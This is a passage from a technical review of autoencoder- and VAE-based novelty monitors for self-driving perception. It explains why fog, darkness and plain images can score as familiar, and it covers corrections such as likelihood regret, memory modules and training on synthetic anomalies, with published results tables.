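Drawing more samples makes the monitor slower. On a desktop graphics card, ten reconstructions took a median of 37 milliseconds, within the 50 milliseconds between frames of the braking system. Twenty took 75 milliseconds, which is too long, although Cai and Koutsoukos describe the method as fast enough for real time. They also tested Deep SVDD with the same kind of p-value, computed over a sliding window of recent frames. It took about 2 milliseconds and detected the rain about as well, which suggests that a detector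 does not need to reconstruct the image. Later beta-VAE detectors scored the latent code instead.

### An autoencoder in a published safety case

Henriksson and colleagues asked what developers gain by supervising one neural network with another. They answered tentatively that safety engineers often use redundant components, but they had no driving network on which to measure the benefit. Borg and Henriksson, who worked on that study, later helped build a system that let them measure it.

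In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete safety case for SMIRK, a system that brakes for pedestrians in the Pro-SiVIC simulator. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its purpose. When radar reports an object that the car would hit within four seconds, an object detector decides whether the camera image shows a pedestrian. A plain autoencoder, not a VAE, checks whether the input resembles the training data. If it does not, SMIRK rejects the object and does not brake.

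Richter and Roy's robot became more careful after an alarm, whereas SMIRK cancels an emergency stop. Borg and colleagues wanted to prevent ghost braking, in which the car brakes hard when no pedestrian is in its way. They allowed at most one false detection per thousand images within 80 metres, and the object detector alone did not meet this limit. The table gives the results on verification images, which the developers had not used to build the system.

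| Requirement | Limit | Object detector alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame windows with two or more misses within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The autoencoder reduced the false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23, and SMIRK then met all four requirements. But it also rejected pedestrians that the object detector had correctly detected in 2,762 images. Correct detections fell by 2,762 both within 50 metres and across all distances, so all these pedestrians were within 50 metres of the car.

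On the developers' test images, the autoencoder had rejected only about 20 correctly detected pedestrians. The developers' images show two simulated people and the verification images show three, none of whom appear in the training data. With so few people, the number of correct detections the autoencoder rejects depends on which people are in the test, and the results give little indication of how many real pedestrians it would reject.

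Several design choices also suit only this simple setting. Borg and colleagues used known outliers to set the threshold, a mean squared error of 0.004, but a monitor that learns only from nominal data has no outliers to use. They switched the check off within 10 metres, where it was highly unreliable. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it in every later frame, so wrongly rejecting a pedestrian once can cancel the braking for the rest of the approach. This rule works only because each scene contains a single object.

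The novel objects were spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids crossing an otherwise empty road, and the autoencoder rejected all of them. The objection to testing highway against city applies here too, since a large geometric solid looks very different from a person. Borg and colleagues acknowledge the problem. One of their main lessons is that simulated data particularly limit the validity of the negative examples, the objects the car should not brake for.

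## Why fog, darkness and plain scenes can score as familiar, since 2018

McAllister and colleagues' VAE gave images from two different buildings nearly the same likelihoods. Also in 2018, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues reported a worse failure in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* Several kinds of generative model consistently gave unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than images like those they were trained on. The unfamiliar images were plainer than the training images. Fog and darkness also make a road scene plainer, so a monitor may score foggy or dark scenes as more familiar than ordinary driving.

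### Higher likelihood for plainer images

Nalisnick and colleagues worked mainly with Glow, a network that turns an image into Gaussian noise through steps that can be reversed. This reversibility makes it possible to compute an exact probability density, whereas a VAE gives only a bound. The table uses bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a more probable image.

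| Training images | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 2.958 | Handwritten digits (MNIST): 1.833 |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 3.464 | House numbers (SVHN): 2.389 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. The likelihoods of the whole unfamiliar set were shifted upwards, so outliers did not cause the gap. VAEs and PixelCNN, a model that predicts an image one pixel at a time, showed the same pattern. When trained on faces or on ImageNet, a large and varied photo collection, Glow also assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers than to images of the kind it was trained on. However, a Glow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10. Averaging five separately trained models made almost no difference, and stopping the training early would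 not have helped either. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per value for the CIFAR-10 model.

A one-pixel example shows how plain scenes can score as familiar. Suppose a model describes the pixel's brightness as a Gaussian with variance 1. For data with the same mean and variance v, the average log-likelihood is −v/2 plus a constant. Leaving out the constant, data like the training set, with v = 1, score −0.5. Data with v = 0.25 score higher, at −0.125, because their values stay closer to the mean, where the density is greatest.

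Nalisnick and colleagues extended this argument to a restricted version of Glow by approximating its log-likelihood with a quadratic function. If two image sets have the same mean, the approximation gives the higher likelihood to the set with less variance. House numbers and CIFAR-10 have roughly equal means, but the house numbers have less variance. Their pixel variances, summed over the image, are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 in the three colour channels, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. Nalisnick and colleagues call the approximation crude, but it correctly predicts their observation that house numbers receive the higher likelihood.

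They also moved the pixel values of both image sets towards middle grey, and the likelihood rose. This is their closest experiment to fog. But the derivation assumes equal means, and real fog often brightens a scene, while night darkens it. A change in average brightness can lower the likelihood by more than the loss of contrast raises it.

### Subtracting the compressed length

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, attribute the effect to image complexity. They averaged the pixels of random-noise images over larger and larger blocks and scored the results with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. The likelihood rose as the blocks grew, although none of the images resembled the training set.

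To measure complexity, they compressed each image with a lossless format such as PNG and divided the compressed size by the number of values. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between this measure and the likelihood was below −0.9 across all their data sets. The compressed size alone would therefore detect novel images about as well as the likelihood does.

Their corrected score subtracts the compressed length L(x) from the negative log-likelihood, with both in bits per dimension:

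S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

A higher S means a more novel image. The following numbers are invented to show how the correction works:

| Frame | Negative log-likelihood | Compressed length | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear street | 3.5 | 4.3 | −0.8 |
| Foggy street | 2.4 | 2.6 | −0.2 |

By likelihood alone, the foggy street is the more familiar of the two by 1.1 bits. But fog also makes the file much smaller, so after the subtraction the foggy street scores 0.6 bits higher on S. A lossless compressor is in effect a general-purpose image model that gives an image a probability of 2^−n, where n is the file size in bits. S therefore compares the trained model with a general-purpose one. The trained model should have a large advantage on nominal frames and a smaller one, or none, on everything else.

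With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the correction raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950 and for traffic signs from 0.609 to 0.931. The gain was small for TinyImageNet, a set of varied photographs, where AUROC rose from 0.663 to 0.716.

The correction is less safe with a VAE. *Likelihood Regret* (Xiao, Yan and Amit, 2020) applied it to a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, with PNG as the compressor. The AUROC rose from 0.193 to 0.912 for house numbers but fell from 1 to 0.032 for random noise, so noise now counted as more familiar than the nominal images. This happens because a VAE's likelihoods span a narrow range. In the paper, the average scores of CIFAR-10 and noise differ by 1.86 for the VAE and 5.33 for Glow. Noise hardly compresses, so the subtraction is large for both models, and with the VAE it outweighs the difference in likelihood. Night-time camera images are often grainy,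 so a corrected VAE score might rate them as familiar for the same reason.

Ren and colleagues had proposed a similar correction, which both Serrà and Xiao describe. It replaces the compressor with a second generative model, trained on randomly perturbed nominal images. This model learns mainly the background, such as the empty area around a digit. The score is the ratio of the two models' likelihoods, so the background's contribution should cancel. Xiao and colleagues found that this worked poorly with VAEs too, with an AUROC of 0.265 for house numbers. They suggest that a VAE's narrow code smooths out the background, leaving less contrast between the two models.

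### The same effect in squared error

Fog can also lower the score of a monitor that uses squared error, even though such a monitor computes no likelihood. Fog blocks part of the light from the scene and adds a pale haze. If it affects every pixel equally, it turns the image x into t·x + b, where t is the share of light that gets through and b is the brightness of the haze.

Let R be the reconstructor, and assume that it is linear and returns any uniform grey image unchanged. Then

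R(t·x + b) = t·R(x) + b

The difference between the foggy frame and its reconstruction is

(t·x + b) − (t·R(x) + b) = t·(x − R(x))

The haze term cancels, so every pixel's difference is multiplied by t and the squared error by t². With t = 0.5, a quarter of the squared error remains.

In the earlier four-pixel example, the image (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8) had the reconstruction (0.25, 0.4, 0.55, 0.8), with a mean squared error of 0.00125. Fog with t = 0.5 and b = 0.45 changes the image to (0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85) and the reconstruction to (0.575, 0.65, 0.725, 0.85), which lowers the error to 0.00031. In fog this dense, the monitor raises an alarm only if the same scene in clear air would have scored more than four times the threshold.

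Fog would not change Pomerleau's correlation score, because it would multiply both the numerator (the average product after the means are removed) and the denominator (the product of the two standard deviations) by t². In the example, the error 1 − ρ is 0.009 with and without fog. Correlation therefore removes the false familiarity but does not detect the fog.

### Why real networks depart from the formula

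The calculation assumes that the reconstructor reproduces the fog. A network that has only learned clear scenes may remove it instead, as the VAE of McAllister and colleagues made the new building look like the training building. Most of their unfamiliar images had codes that were unlikely for training images, but most of those codes were still within the range that the decoder had learned to turn into plausible training scenes.

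If a network in the four-pixel example returned the clear reconstruction (0.25, 0.4, 0.55, 0.8) for the foggy image, the mean squared error would be 0.049. The same fog can therefore cut the score to a quarter of its nominal value or multiply it by 39, depending on whether the reconstruction keeps the haze. A real network's score can fall anywhere between these extremes.

Other assumptions also fail in practice:

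- Networks contain bias terms, fixed numbers added in each layer, so their output need not shrink in proportion to their input.
- A network reproduces uniform brightness only if it has learned to. If the nominal frames all had similar brightness, the haze itself may cause a large error.
- Real fog thickens with distance. If half the light gets through from an object 50 metres away, only a quarter gets through from 100 metres. The squared error then falls to a quarter for the nearer object and a sixteenth for the farther one, so the distant part of the scene contributes least to the score.

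A filter that lays the same haze over every pixel fits the formula much better than real fog does, which affects how much a test with artificial fog can prove. According to *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, most papers on such shifts alter existing test images, while some use driving simulators such as CARLA.

### Darkness and the choice of decoder

Darkness without haze multiplies the image by t and adds nothing. A network of ReLU units without bias terms scales its output by the same factor, even though it is not linear, so its squared error is multiplied by t². It reconstructs a completely black frame with no error. Zhou (2022), in *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, gives this all-zero image as an example of a novel input that an autoencoder reconstructs perfectly.

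Zhou also derives an upper bound on the squared-error distance that grows roughly in proportion to the size of the input, and proposes a normalised distance to remove this dependence. The derivation is for autoencoders that reconstruct a classifier's internal features. For camera frames, it supports the general point that small inputs tend to produce small errors.

A VAE's likelihood can also favour dark frames because of the probability distribution its decoder outputs for each pixel. Some distributions give certain brightness levels a higher density even when the reconstruction is perfect. *Robust outlier detection by de-biasing VAE likelihoods* (Chauhan, Mohan U and colleagues, 2021) examined the continuous Bernoulli, a distribution for values between 0 and 1. Uniform images that were nearly black or nearly white received higher likelihoods than grey ones. Among clothing images, the likelihood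 was highest for those with many black pixels. The Gaussian decoder with a fixed standard deviation, which is equivalent to squared error, does not have this bias because it gives every perfect reconstruction the same likelihood.

The effect of contrast also depends on the decoder. With the continuous Bernoulli, faces that stood out strongly from a dark background had the highest likelihoods. Chauhan and colleagues found that a VAE rebuilt low-contrast images better when its decoder output a separate probability for each of the 256 possible pixel values. Fog lowers contrast, so it could raise the likelihood under the second decoder and lower it under the first.

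Two corrections together raised the AUROC for detecting digits with a VAE trained on clothing from below 0.5 to 1. The first removes the brightness bias by subtracting the log-likelihood that a perfect reconstruction would receive. The second, contrast stretching, rescales each image so that its 5th percentile of brightness becomes 0 and its 95th becomes 1.

Contrast stretching, like correlation, hides uniform fog. The fog scales and shifts both percentiles by the same t and b as every other pixel, so the stretched foggy frame is identical to the stretched clear one. This is useful for finding unfamiliar objects in fog, but not for detecting the fog itself.

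### When fog raised the score and when it did not

In images from the Pro-SiVIC simulator, fog raised the novelty score of Henriksson and colleagues' VAE and the reconstruction error of Kratz's Deep SVDD autoencoder, but Kratz's ALOCC autoencoder usually reconstructed foggy frames better than clear ones. ALOCC's autoencoder may have reproduced the haze while Deep SVDD's removed it, but confirming this would require comparing their reconstructions.

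In other simulators, bad weather mostly raised the score, as in Cai and Koutsoukos's rain test in CARLA and Stocco and colleagues' runs in the Udacity simulator. The evidence that darkness lowers the score comes from datasets of small images, such as the clothing images Chauhan and colleagues used, not from night driving.

If fog can either raise or lower the score, engineers could set an alarm for unusually low scores as well as high ones. Nalisnick and colleagues later proposed such a test, which checks whether the average likelihood of a batch of images is typical of the training data. Chauhan and colleagues note that it works best on batches and relatively poorly on single images. A camera supplies a batch every second, but neighbouring frames are so alike that they add little independent evidence. The test cannot detect fog that leaves the score within the nominal range, as may have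 happened with Kratz's GPND autoencoder, whose result for fog was close to chance.

### Likelihood regret

Xiao and colleagues designed likelihood regret specifically for VAEs. It measures how much better the VAE could explain a frame if its code were chosen for that frame alone. A monitor computes it in four steps:

1. The encoder processes the frame and outputs the means μ and standard deviations σ of its code. The monitor estimates the frame's log-likelihood with this code.
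2. The decoder stays fixed while an optimiser adjusts μ and σ, in small steps, to raise the ELBO of this one frame.
3. After a set number of steps, the monitor estimates the log-likelihood again with the improved code.
4. The regret is the second estimate minus the first.

Suppose the search raises a clear frame's estimated log-likelihood from −900 to −890 and a foggy frame's from −700 to −640. The foggy frame has the higher likelihood both before and after the search, but its regret is 60, against 10 for the clear frame. Any advantage the foggy frame gains from being plain raises both of its estimates, so it largely cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The regret therefore mainly measures the encoder's error in choosing the code.

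The search is necessary because the encoder is trained to produce codes in a single pass that are good on average for nominal frames, not the best code for each frame. The best code depends on what the decoder outputs for it, and there is no general formula for finding it when the decoder is nonlinear. The optimiser has to try a code, run the decoder, work out which change would reduce the reconstruction error, and repeat. It must start again with every frame because the best code differs between frames.

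Xiao and colleagues obtained slightly better results by adjusting the encoder's weights instead of adjusting μ and σ directly. The table gives the AUROC for the encoder-weight version.

| VAE trained on | Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Likelihood regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.201 | 0.988 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.193 | 0.875 |
| CIFAR-10 | Uniform colour | 0.258 | 0.974 |
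| CIFAR-10 | Faces (CelebA) | 0.465 | 0.714 |
| CIFAR-10 | Indoor and outdoor scenes (LSUN) | 0.494 | 0.691 |

The decoder must stay fixed because an optimiser with enough freedom can fit any image, familiar or not. When Xiao and colleagues let it adjust the decoder too, the AUROC for house numbers fell from 0.875 to 0.195. The weakest results in the table are for faces and scenes, whose texture resembles that of CIFAR-10. Ordinary and novel road scenes may be similarly close in texture, so the near-perfect results for digits and uniform colours are weak evidence of how well the method would work for driving.

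Regret can also miss fog. If the encoder finds a good code for a foggy frame, the search has little to improve and the regret is small. A model that keeps only the principal components already finds the code with the lowest squared error for every frame, so a regret based on squared error would always be zero.

Computing one regret score took just under 0.3 seconds on average for these small images, but a camera running at ten frames a second allows 0.1 seconds per frame. Chauhan and colleagues' corrections need a single pass through the VAE and ran 50 to 100 times faster than regret.

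### A comparison on driving cameras

Hell, Hinz and colleagues (2021), in *Monitoring perception reliability in autonomous driving*, tested likelihood regret on images from driving cameras. They monitored a network that estimates depth, the distance to each part of the scene. They trained a VAE on data similar to the depth network's training data and compared three scores: the VAE's reconstruction error, likelihood regret, and SSD. SSD scores a frame by its distance from nominal frames in the feature space of a network trained without labels.

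Reconstruction error did not consistently separate familiar from unfamiliar data across the scenarios. Hell and colleagues judge that regret and SSD both separated them fairly well, and report that both scores correlated highly with the depth network's error. Regret came from the same kind of model as reconstruction error, so its better result suggests that the choice of score was part of the problem.

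The correlation is some evidence that a separate monitor can predict the task network's mistakes, a question Pomerleau had left open. But the correlation may reflect only the difference between familiar and unfamiliar scenes, which is also the weakness of his test on the widening road.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2023), Hornauer, Holzbock and Belagiannis rebuilt the input image from a depth network's own features and used the reconstruction error as the novelty score. As in ALVINN, the score depends on the same features as the task. In one example, a depth network trained on KITTI, a collection of real drives, made large errors on Virtual KITTI, a computer-generated counterpart.

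### Explanations from 2025 and 2026

Later work has not settled on a single cause. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) agrees with Serrà and colleagues that the failure is strongest when the training images are more complex than the unfamiliar ones. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) lists several rival explanations, including Havtorn and colleagues' theory that familiar and unfamiliar images share low-level features.

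Better generative models do not reliably solve the problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) compares models of various sizes trained on faces and finds no strong link between a model's quality and its ability to detect CIFAR-10 images. It also reports that a Diffusion Transformer, a much newer type of image generator, can fail catastrophically at the task. A larger VAE may therefore not fix a monitor that misses fog.

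In August 2026, *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* still described the likelihood paradox as a limit on the reliability of such scores. It argues that likelihood ratios and regret reduce the model's output to one or a few numbers and discard other information inside the model. Its method keeps the likelihoods from every node of the model, but it evaluates batches of inputs instead of single inputs.

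Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, changes the input instead of the score. The method compares each image with a stored bank of nominal images and perturbs it more strongly the less it resembles them. This makes a plain but unfamiliar image more complex, which lowers its likelihood. On standard benchmarks, unfamiliar images then received lower likelihoods than nominal ones, without retraining. This held even when Kim gave the model only meaningless noise in place of each image, so the information about novelty in that test can only have come from the comparison with the stored images.

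## Autoencoders that reproduce novel objects too well, since 2018

A detailed, clearly visible object can also receive a low score if the autoencoder has learned to reconstruct more than its training data. Bouman and Heskes list several groups that observed this, including Zong and colleagues, who reported in 2018 that some anomalies had reconstruction errors in the normal range. This can happen because training lowers the error on nominal frames but does not constrain the error on other inputs.

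### The linear case

Suppose the nominal data are points (x, y) with y = x and both values between −1 and 1. A linear autoencoder with one hidden unit can reconstruct them exactly. Its encoder computes z = (x + y) / 2, and its decoder outputs (z, z).

The autoencoder encodes the point (10, 10) as z = 10 and reconstructs it with zero error, although it lies almost 13 units from the nearest training point. It encodes (0.5, −0.5) as z = 0 and reconstructs it as (0, 0), with a squared error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, although this point is only 0.7 units from the nearest training point. The error measures the distance to the line y = x, which continues far beyond the data.

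Bouman and Heskes, building on work by Bourlard and Kamp from 1988, prove the same for every linear autoencoder trained to its optimum. Let the data have mean zero, and let V be the matrix whose q columns are the principal components, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The autoencoder rebuilds a row vector x as xVVᵀ. Now choose any q numbers c and form the input a = cVᵀ. Then

aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a

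because VᵀV is the identity matrix. The error is zero for every c, and a large c puts the input as far from the training data as one likes.

Pixel values are bounded, which limits how far a camera image can be from the training data, but mixtures of images stay within those bounds. If a linear autoencoder returns two road images unchanged, it also returns their average unchanged. That average is a double exposure that shows both roads at half strength and was not in the training data.

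### Extrapolation and interpolation in real networks

Networks with ReLU units can behave the same way. Bouman and Heskes show that, for points on the diagonal, a simple ReLU autoencoder can learn the same weights, plus a bias that keeps its hidden unit active, so it still reproduces (10, 10) exactly. They argue that larger networks can also become linear beyond the edge of the data, a property that Hein and colleagues' result on confidence relies on.

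The tests used two-dimensional data with 100 points per cluster, and the autoencoders compressed each point to a single number. With one cluster, a ReLU autoencoder extrapolated, so its error was lower in a region well outside the data than in much of the area the data occupied. With two clusters, it interpolated, producing a region of low error between them. Sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large inputs, reduced the extrapolation but left an area of low error between the clusters.

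Bouman and Heskes then trained a convolutional autoencoder with a code of two numbers on selected handwritten digits. They decoded a grid of codes into artificial images, passed each image through the full autoencoder and looked for images with low reconstruction error.

| Training digits | Error of the artificial image | Lowest error of any training image |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 and 7 | 0.014 | 8.47 |
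| 0 and 1 | 0.022 | 1.61 |

The first image resembles no particular digit, and the second mixes features of 0 and 1. Both would pass any threshold set on the training images. Bouman and Heskes found them by searching the decoder's own output, which proves that such inputs exist but does not show how often a camera would record one. Another region of low error contained slanted 1s, which were uncommon in the training set but valid. A monitor needs this kind of generalisation to avoid false alarms on unusual but harmless scenes.

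The failure was easy to find with some random starting weights and choices of digits, but not with others. In some runs, a region of low error disappeared after one pass through the training data and reappeared after the next. Good results on nominal frames therefore don't show that a network is free of such regions. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for them before relying on the network, using an optimiser instead of a grid if the latent code has many dimensions.

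### Unfamiliar objects with familiar parts

On a road, an object made of familiar parts is probably a more common problem than a mixture of two scenes. Gong, Liu and colleagues suggest in *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly* (2019) that an autoencoder is likely to rebuild an anomaly well if the anomaly shares local patterns, such as edges, with the training images, or if the decoder is too powerful.

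A convolutional decoder builds an image from small filters that it applies at every position. After training on streets and cars, the filters can produce straight edges, shadows and smooth surfaces. A sofa in the road is made of similar parts. If the code holds enough detail about where these parts are, the decoder can reconstruct the sofa even if the training data contained no sofas.

Gong and colleagues found that a plain autoencoder trained only on images of the digit 5 could rebuild a 9. Another, trained on surveillance video of pedestrians, rebuilt a vehicle and a bicycle on the pavement well but made scattered errors elsewhere in the frame.

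### Codes that are too wide or too narrow

In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (September 2026), Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues describe two opposite ways such detectors fail. Their explanation starts from the fact that nominal data usually come in several kinds.

If one kind of nominal data lies on the horizontal axis and another on the vertical axis, a linear autoencoder with two hidden units can rebuild both. It must also rebuild (1, 1), because the sum of any two possible outputs of a linear network is another possible output. That point has zero reconstruction error, even though it belongs to neither kind and lies one unit from each axis. Yamaç and colleagues call this join blindness, and they regard both the interpolation and the extrapolation found by Bouman and Heskes as forms of it.

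With one hidden unit, the autoencoder cannot rebuild both axes, so some nominal points get high errors and cause false alarms. If the kinds have features in common, a narrow code tends to keep the shared features and drop the others, which Yamaç and colleagues call meet preference. They derive a condition for a linear autoencoder. Let there be M equally common kinds of data. A shared feature has variance σ_W² in all of them, and a specific feature has variance σ_C² in one kind and is absent from the rest. Over the whole data set the specific feature's variance is only σ_C² / M, so the code keeps the shared feature first if

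σ_W² > σ_C² / M

With ten equally common kinds of road scene, a feature found only in tunnels, with variance 5 there, averages 0.5 across all scenes. The autoencoder keeps a shared feature with variance 1 instead, so ordinary tunnels may trigger the novelty alarm.

Detection works best if the network can output every kind of nominal data and nothing else. Yamaç and colleagues prove that, of all output sets that contain the nominal data, this one lies farthest from novel inputs. In the example with two axes, only a nonlinear network can produce such a set. It also needs a code wide enough for the specific features, and a training signal that discourages it from rebuilding anything else. The proofs concern the distance from an input to the nearest possible output. An ordinary autoencoder is not guaranteed to return that output, so its reconstruction error may be larger.

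Yamaç and colleagues reproduced Bouman and Heskes's autoencoder, which reached an AUROC of 0.866 in distinguishing the digits 4, 5 and 7 from the other seven. Widening its code from two numbers to nine raised the AUROC to 0.893.

### Vehicles on an empty highway

Mosin and Staron tested whether autoencoders could detect objects in driving images. They made the task deliberately simple, using empty highways as nominal data and treating any vehicle as an anomaly. In a pilot study on real KITTI images, they trained on 266 empty roads and tested on 57 other empty roads and 31 roads with vehicles. Reconstruction error reached an AUROC of only 0.613. The autoencoder reconstructed an empty road and a road with a silver car similarly, and tree edges also caused errors.

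They moved to simulators for more suitable images and control over their content. The first set came from Pro-SiVIC, with 256 images of empty roads for training, and 100 images of empty roads and 31 with vehicles for testing. They tried both reconstruction error and a score computed from the latent code with a standard method that draws a boundary around nominal examples. The table gives ranges where the paper reports two slightly different values. The false-alarm columns show how many empty-road images trigger an alarm when the threshold is low enough to flag every image with a vehicle.

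| Test images | AUROC, reconstruction error | AUROC, latent code | False alarms, reconstruction error | False alarms, latent code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original colours | 0.976 | 0.954 | 61% | 13% |
| Yellow vehicles recoloured grey | 0.95–0.97 | 0.95 | 52% | 14% |
| All images in greyscale | 0.70–0.73 | 0.87 | 82% | 65% |

With the original colours, reconstruction error had the higher AUROC but produced more than four times as many false alarms. Most of the difference in false alarms is due to one image. If the monitor is allowed to miss one of the 31 images with vehicles, its false-alarm rate falls from 61% to 5%.

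Colour also had a strong effect. Recolouring one yellow car grey lowered the score of its image from 0.246 to 0.101. An autoencoder could produce such a low score without being able to reconstruct the car, because replacing a grey car with plain grey road would change the pixel values little.

The second set came from CARLA, whose images are more detailed. It had 389 images of empty roads for training, and 48 of empty roads and 50 with vehicles for testing. Mosin and Staron compared a small network of 3 million parameters with a large one of 22 million, each with and without skip connections, which pass the output of encoder layers directly to the decoder, bypassing the narrow layer. They also tested four designs from Stocco and colleagues, two of which appear below. All figures are AUROCs for reconstruction error after 1,000 passes through the training data.

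| Autoencoder | Pro-SiVIC | CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Small, with skip connections | 0.976 | 0.525 |
| Small, without | 0.808 | 0.929 |
| Large, with skip connections | 0.898 | 0.993 |
| Large, without | 0.902 | 0.332 |
| Stocco's convolutional autoencoder | 0.813 | 0.903 |
| Stocco's VAE | 0.845 | 0.202 |

The best result in each simulator came from a network with skip connections, although these should make novel objects easier to copy by letting information reach the decoder without passing through the code. Mosin and Staron attribute this to skip connections helping the network learn to rebuild nominal images. That explanation is incomplete, because on CARLA the small network did much worse with skip connections than without them.

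With Stocco's VAE on CARLA, images with vehicles usually had lower errors than images of empty roads. The vehicles' smooth panels may have hidden detailed scenery, which would be another case of plain images scoring as familiar, but Mosin and Staron did not test this. The CARLA comparison has only 98 test images and gives no spread over random seeds, so small differences between designs mean little, but the difference between 0.993 and 0.332 is too large to dismiss on those grounds. Mosin and Staron needed test images with vehicles to find out which design worked, so developers with only nominal data could not have made the comparison.

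### A narrower code and a semantic error

To try to keep an autoencoder from reconstructing novel inputs, Rausch and colleagues chose its layers to match the number of classes the monitored system distinguishes. They trained it on 30,000 images of handwritten digits, leaving out 2, 3 and 5. They then tested it on 100 images of known digits, 100 of the omitted digits and 100 of letters, with the threshold set at the 99th percentile of the training errors.

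Their main rule is that the code for n known classes should contain between log₂ n (rounded up) and n numbers, which is three to seven here. Other rules set the number of layers and how quickly they narrow.

| Detector (sizes of hidden layers) | False alarms on known digits | Omitted digits missed |
|---|---|---|
| Richter and Roy's design (50-50-50) | 0% | 83% |
| Narrower code (50-7-50) | 2% | 57% |
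| All three rules (512-128-7-128-512) | 8% | 8% |
| Same network with semantic error | 20% | 0% |

All four detectors flagged every letter. An ordinary classifier with a 99% confidence threshold missed 14% of the omitted digits and 69% of the letters.

Narrowing the code helped, but keeping it at seven numbers and adding more and larger layers around it helped more, as the third row shows. Rausch and colleagues found this design by experiment within the limits of their rules, so, as in the CARLA comparison, identifying it required novel examples. The 8% false-alarm rate is well above the 1% expected from the threshold. The larger network may have fitted its training images so closely that a threshold based on training errors was too low.

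The semantic error compares classes instead of pixels. The perception network classifies both the original image and the reconstruction, and the monitor raises an alarm if the two classes differ. If the autoencoder turns an unfamiliar digit into a similar familiar one, the class may change even if few pixels do.

Rausch and colleagues consider false alarms less critical than missed novelty, but a 20% false-alarm rate at ten frames a second would mean two false alarms every second of ordinary driving. The semantic error also requires a second run of the perception network for each frame and makes the monitor dependent on that network. The monitor could miss an obstacle that the network fails to recognise in both the original and the reconstruction, because the two outputs would then match.

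Rausch and colleagues improved detection by narrowing the code from 50 numbers to seven, while Yamaç and colleagues improved it by widening theirs from two to nine. The two results are consistent with a best width for digits somewhere between two and 50. Neither paper gives a width for road scenes, which vary in far more ways.

### Rebuilding from a memory of nominal codes

Gong and colleagues kept the autoencoder but prevented the decoder from using the new input's code directly. Their network, MemAE, builds a replacement from stored codes:

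1. The encoder computes a code z for the input.
2. The memory module measures the similarity between z and each of N stored vectors, which training has adjusted to represent typical nominal data.
3. A softmax turns the similarities into weights that sum to one.
4. The module sets weights below a small threshold, between 1/N and 3/N, to zero and rescales the others.
5. The decoder receives the weighted sum of the stored vectors and rebuilds the input from it.

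The fourth step matters because a mixture of many stored vectors, each with a small weight, could still reproduce an anomaly. When a MemAE trained on images of the digit 5 received a 9, it returned a 5 of similar shape, and the reconstruction error was large.

| Test | Plain autoencoder, AUROC | MemAE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 0.962 | 0.975 |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 0.571 | 0.609 |
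| Surveillance video, UCSD-Ped2 | 0.917 | 0.941 |
| Surveillance video, CUHK Avenue | 0.810 | 0.833 |
| Surveillance video, ShanghaiTech | 0.697 | 0.712 |

The gains are consistent but small. On UCSD-Ped2, an autoencoder without a memory achieved about half of the improvement, reaching 0.929, when trained to keep most numbers in its code near zero. For video, each of the 2,000 stored vectors describes a small area of the scene, so the network might still accurately reconstruct an unfamiliar object made of familiar areas. The memory adds almost no computing time, since both networks needed about 26 milliseconds per frame.

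Bouman and Heskes object that a memory module severely reduces the network's ability to reconstruct and makes it harder to train. On the road, this could cause false alarms on rare nominal scenes that the stored vectors represent poorly. Gong and colleagues report only AUROCs for their image and video tests, so the number of false alarms is unknown. In a test on network traffic, where they did set a threshold, the memory raised precision from 0.933 to 0.963 and the true positive rate from 0.936 to 0.966. It therefore reduced false alarms in that test, but network records of 120 values are much simpler than camera frames.

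### Training on synthetic anomalies

Another approach is to train the network to remove alterations from its inputs. In *Learning Not to Reconstruct Anomalies* (2021), Astrid, Zaheer and colleagues replace a nominal input with an altered version, called a pseudo-anomaly, with probability p, and always use the unaltered original as the training target. For example, given a road image with an unfamiliar shape pasted onto it, the network would have to return the road without the shape, and the difference between input and output would show where the shape was.

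The choice of alterations limits what the network learns to remove. *Exploiting Autoencoder's Weakness to Generate Pseudo Anomalies* (2024), by Astrid, Zaheer and colleagues, therefore trains a second autoencoder to generate them. The second autoencoder learns to add as much noise as the first can still reproduce, and the first then learns to remove that noise. Bouman and Heskes call the results promising but point out that Astrid and colleagues do not measure how much of the gain comes from the first autoencoder reproducing inputs unlike its training data less well.

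Yamaç and colleagues add a penalty for copying the altered input. Let s be the original, s̃ the altered version, ŝ the network's output for s̃, and d a measure of distance. The loss is

d(ŝ, s) + max(0, α·d(s̃, s) − d(ŝ, s̃))

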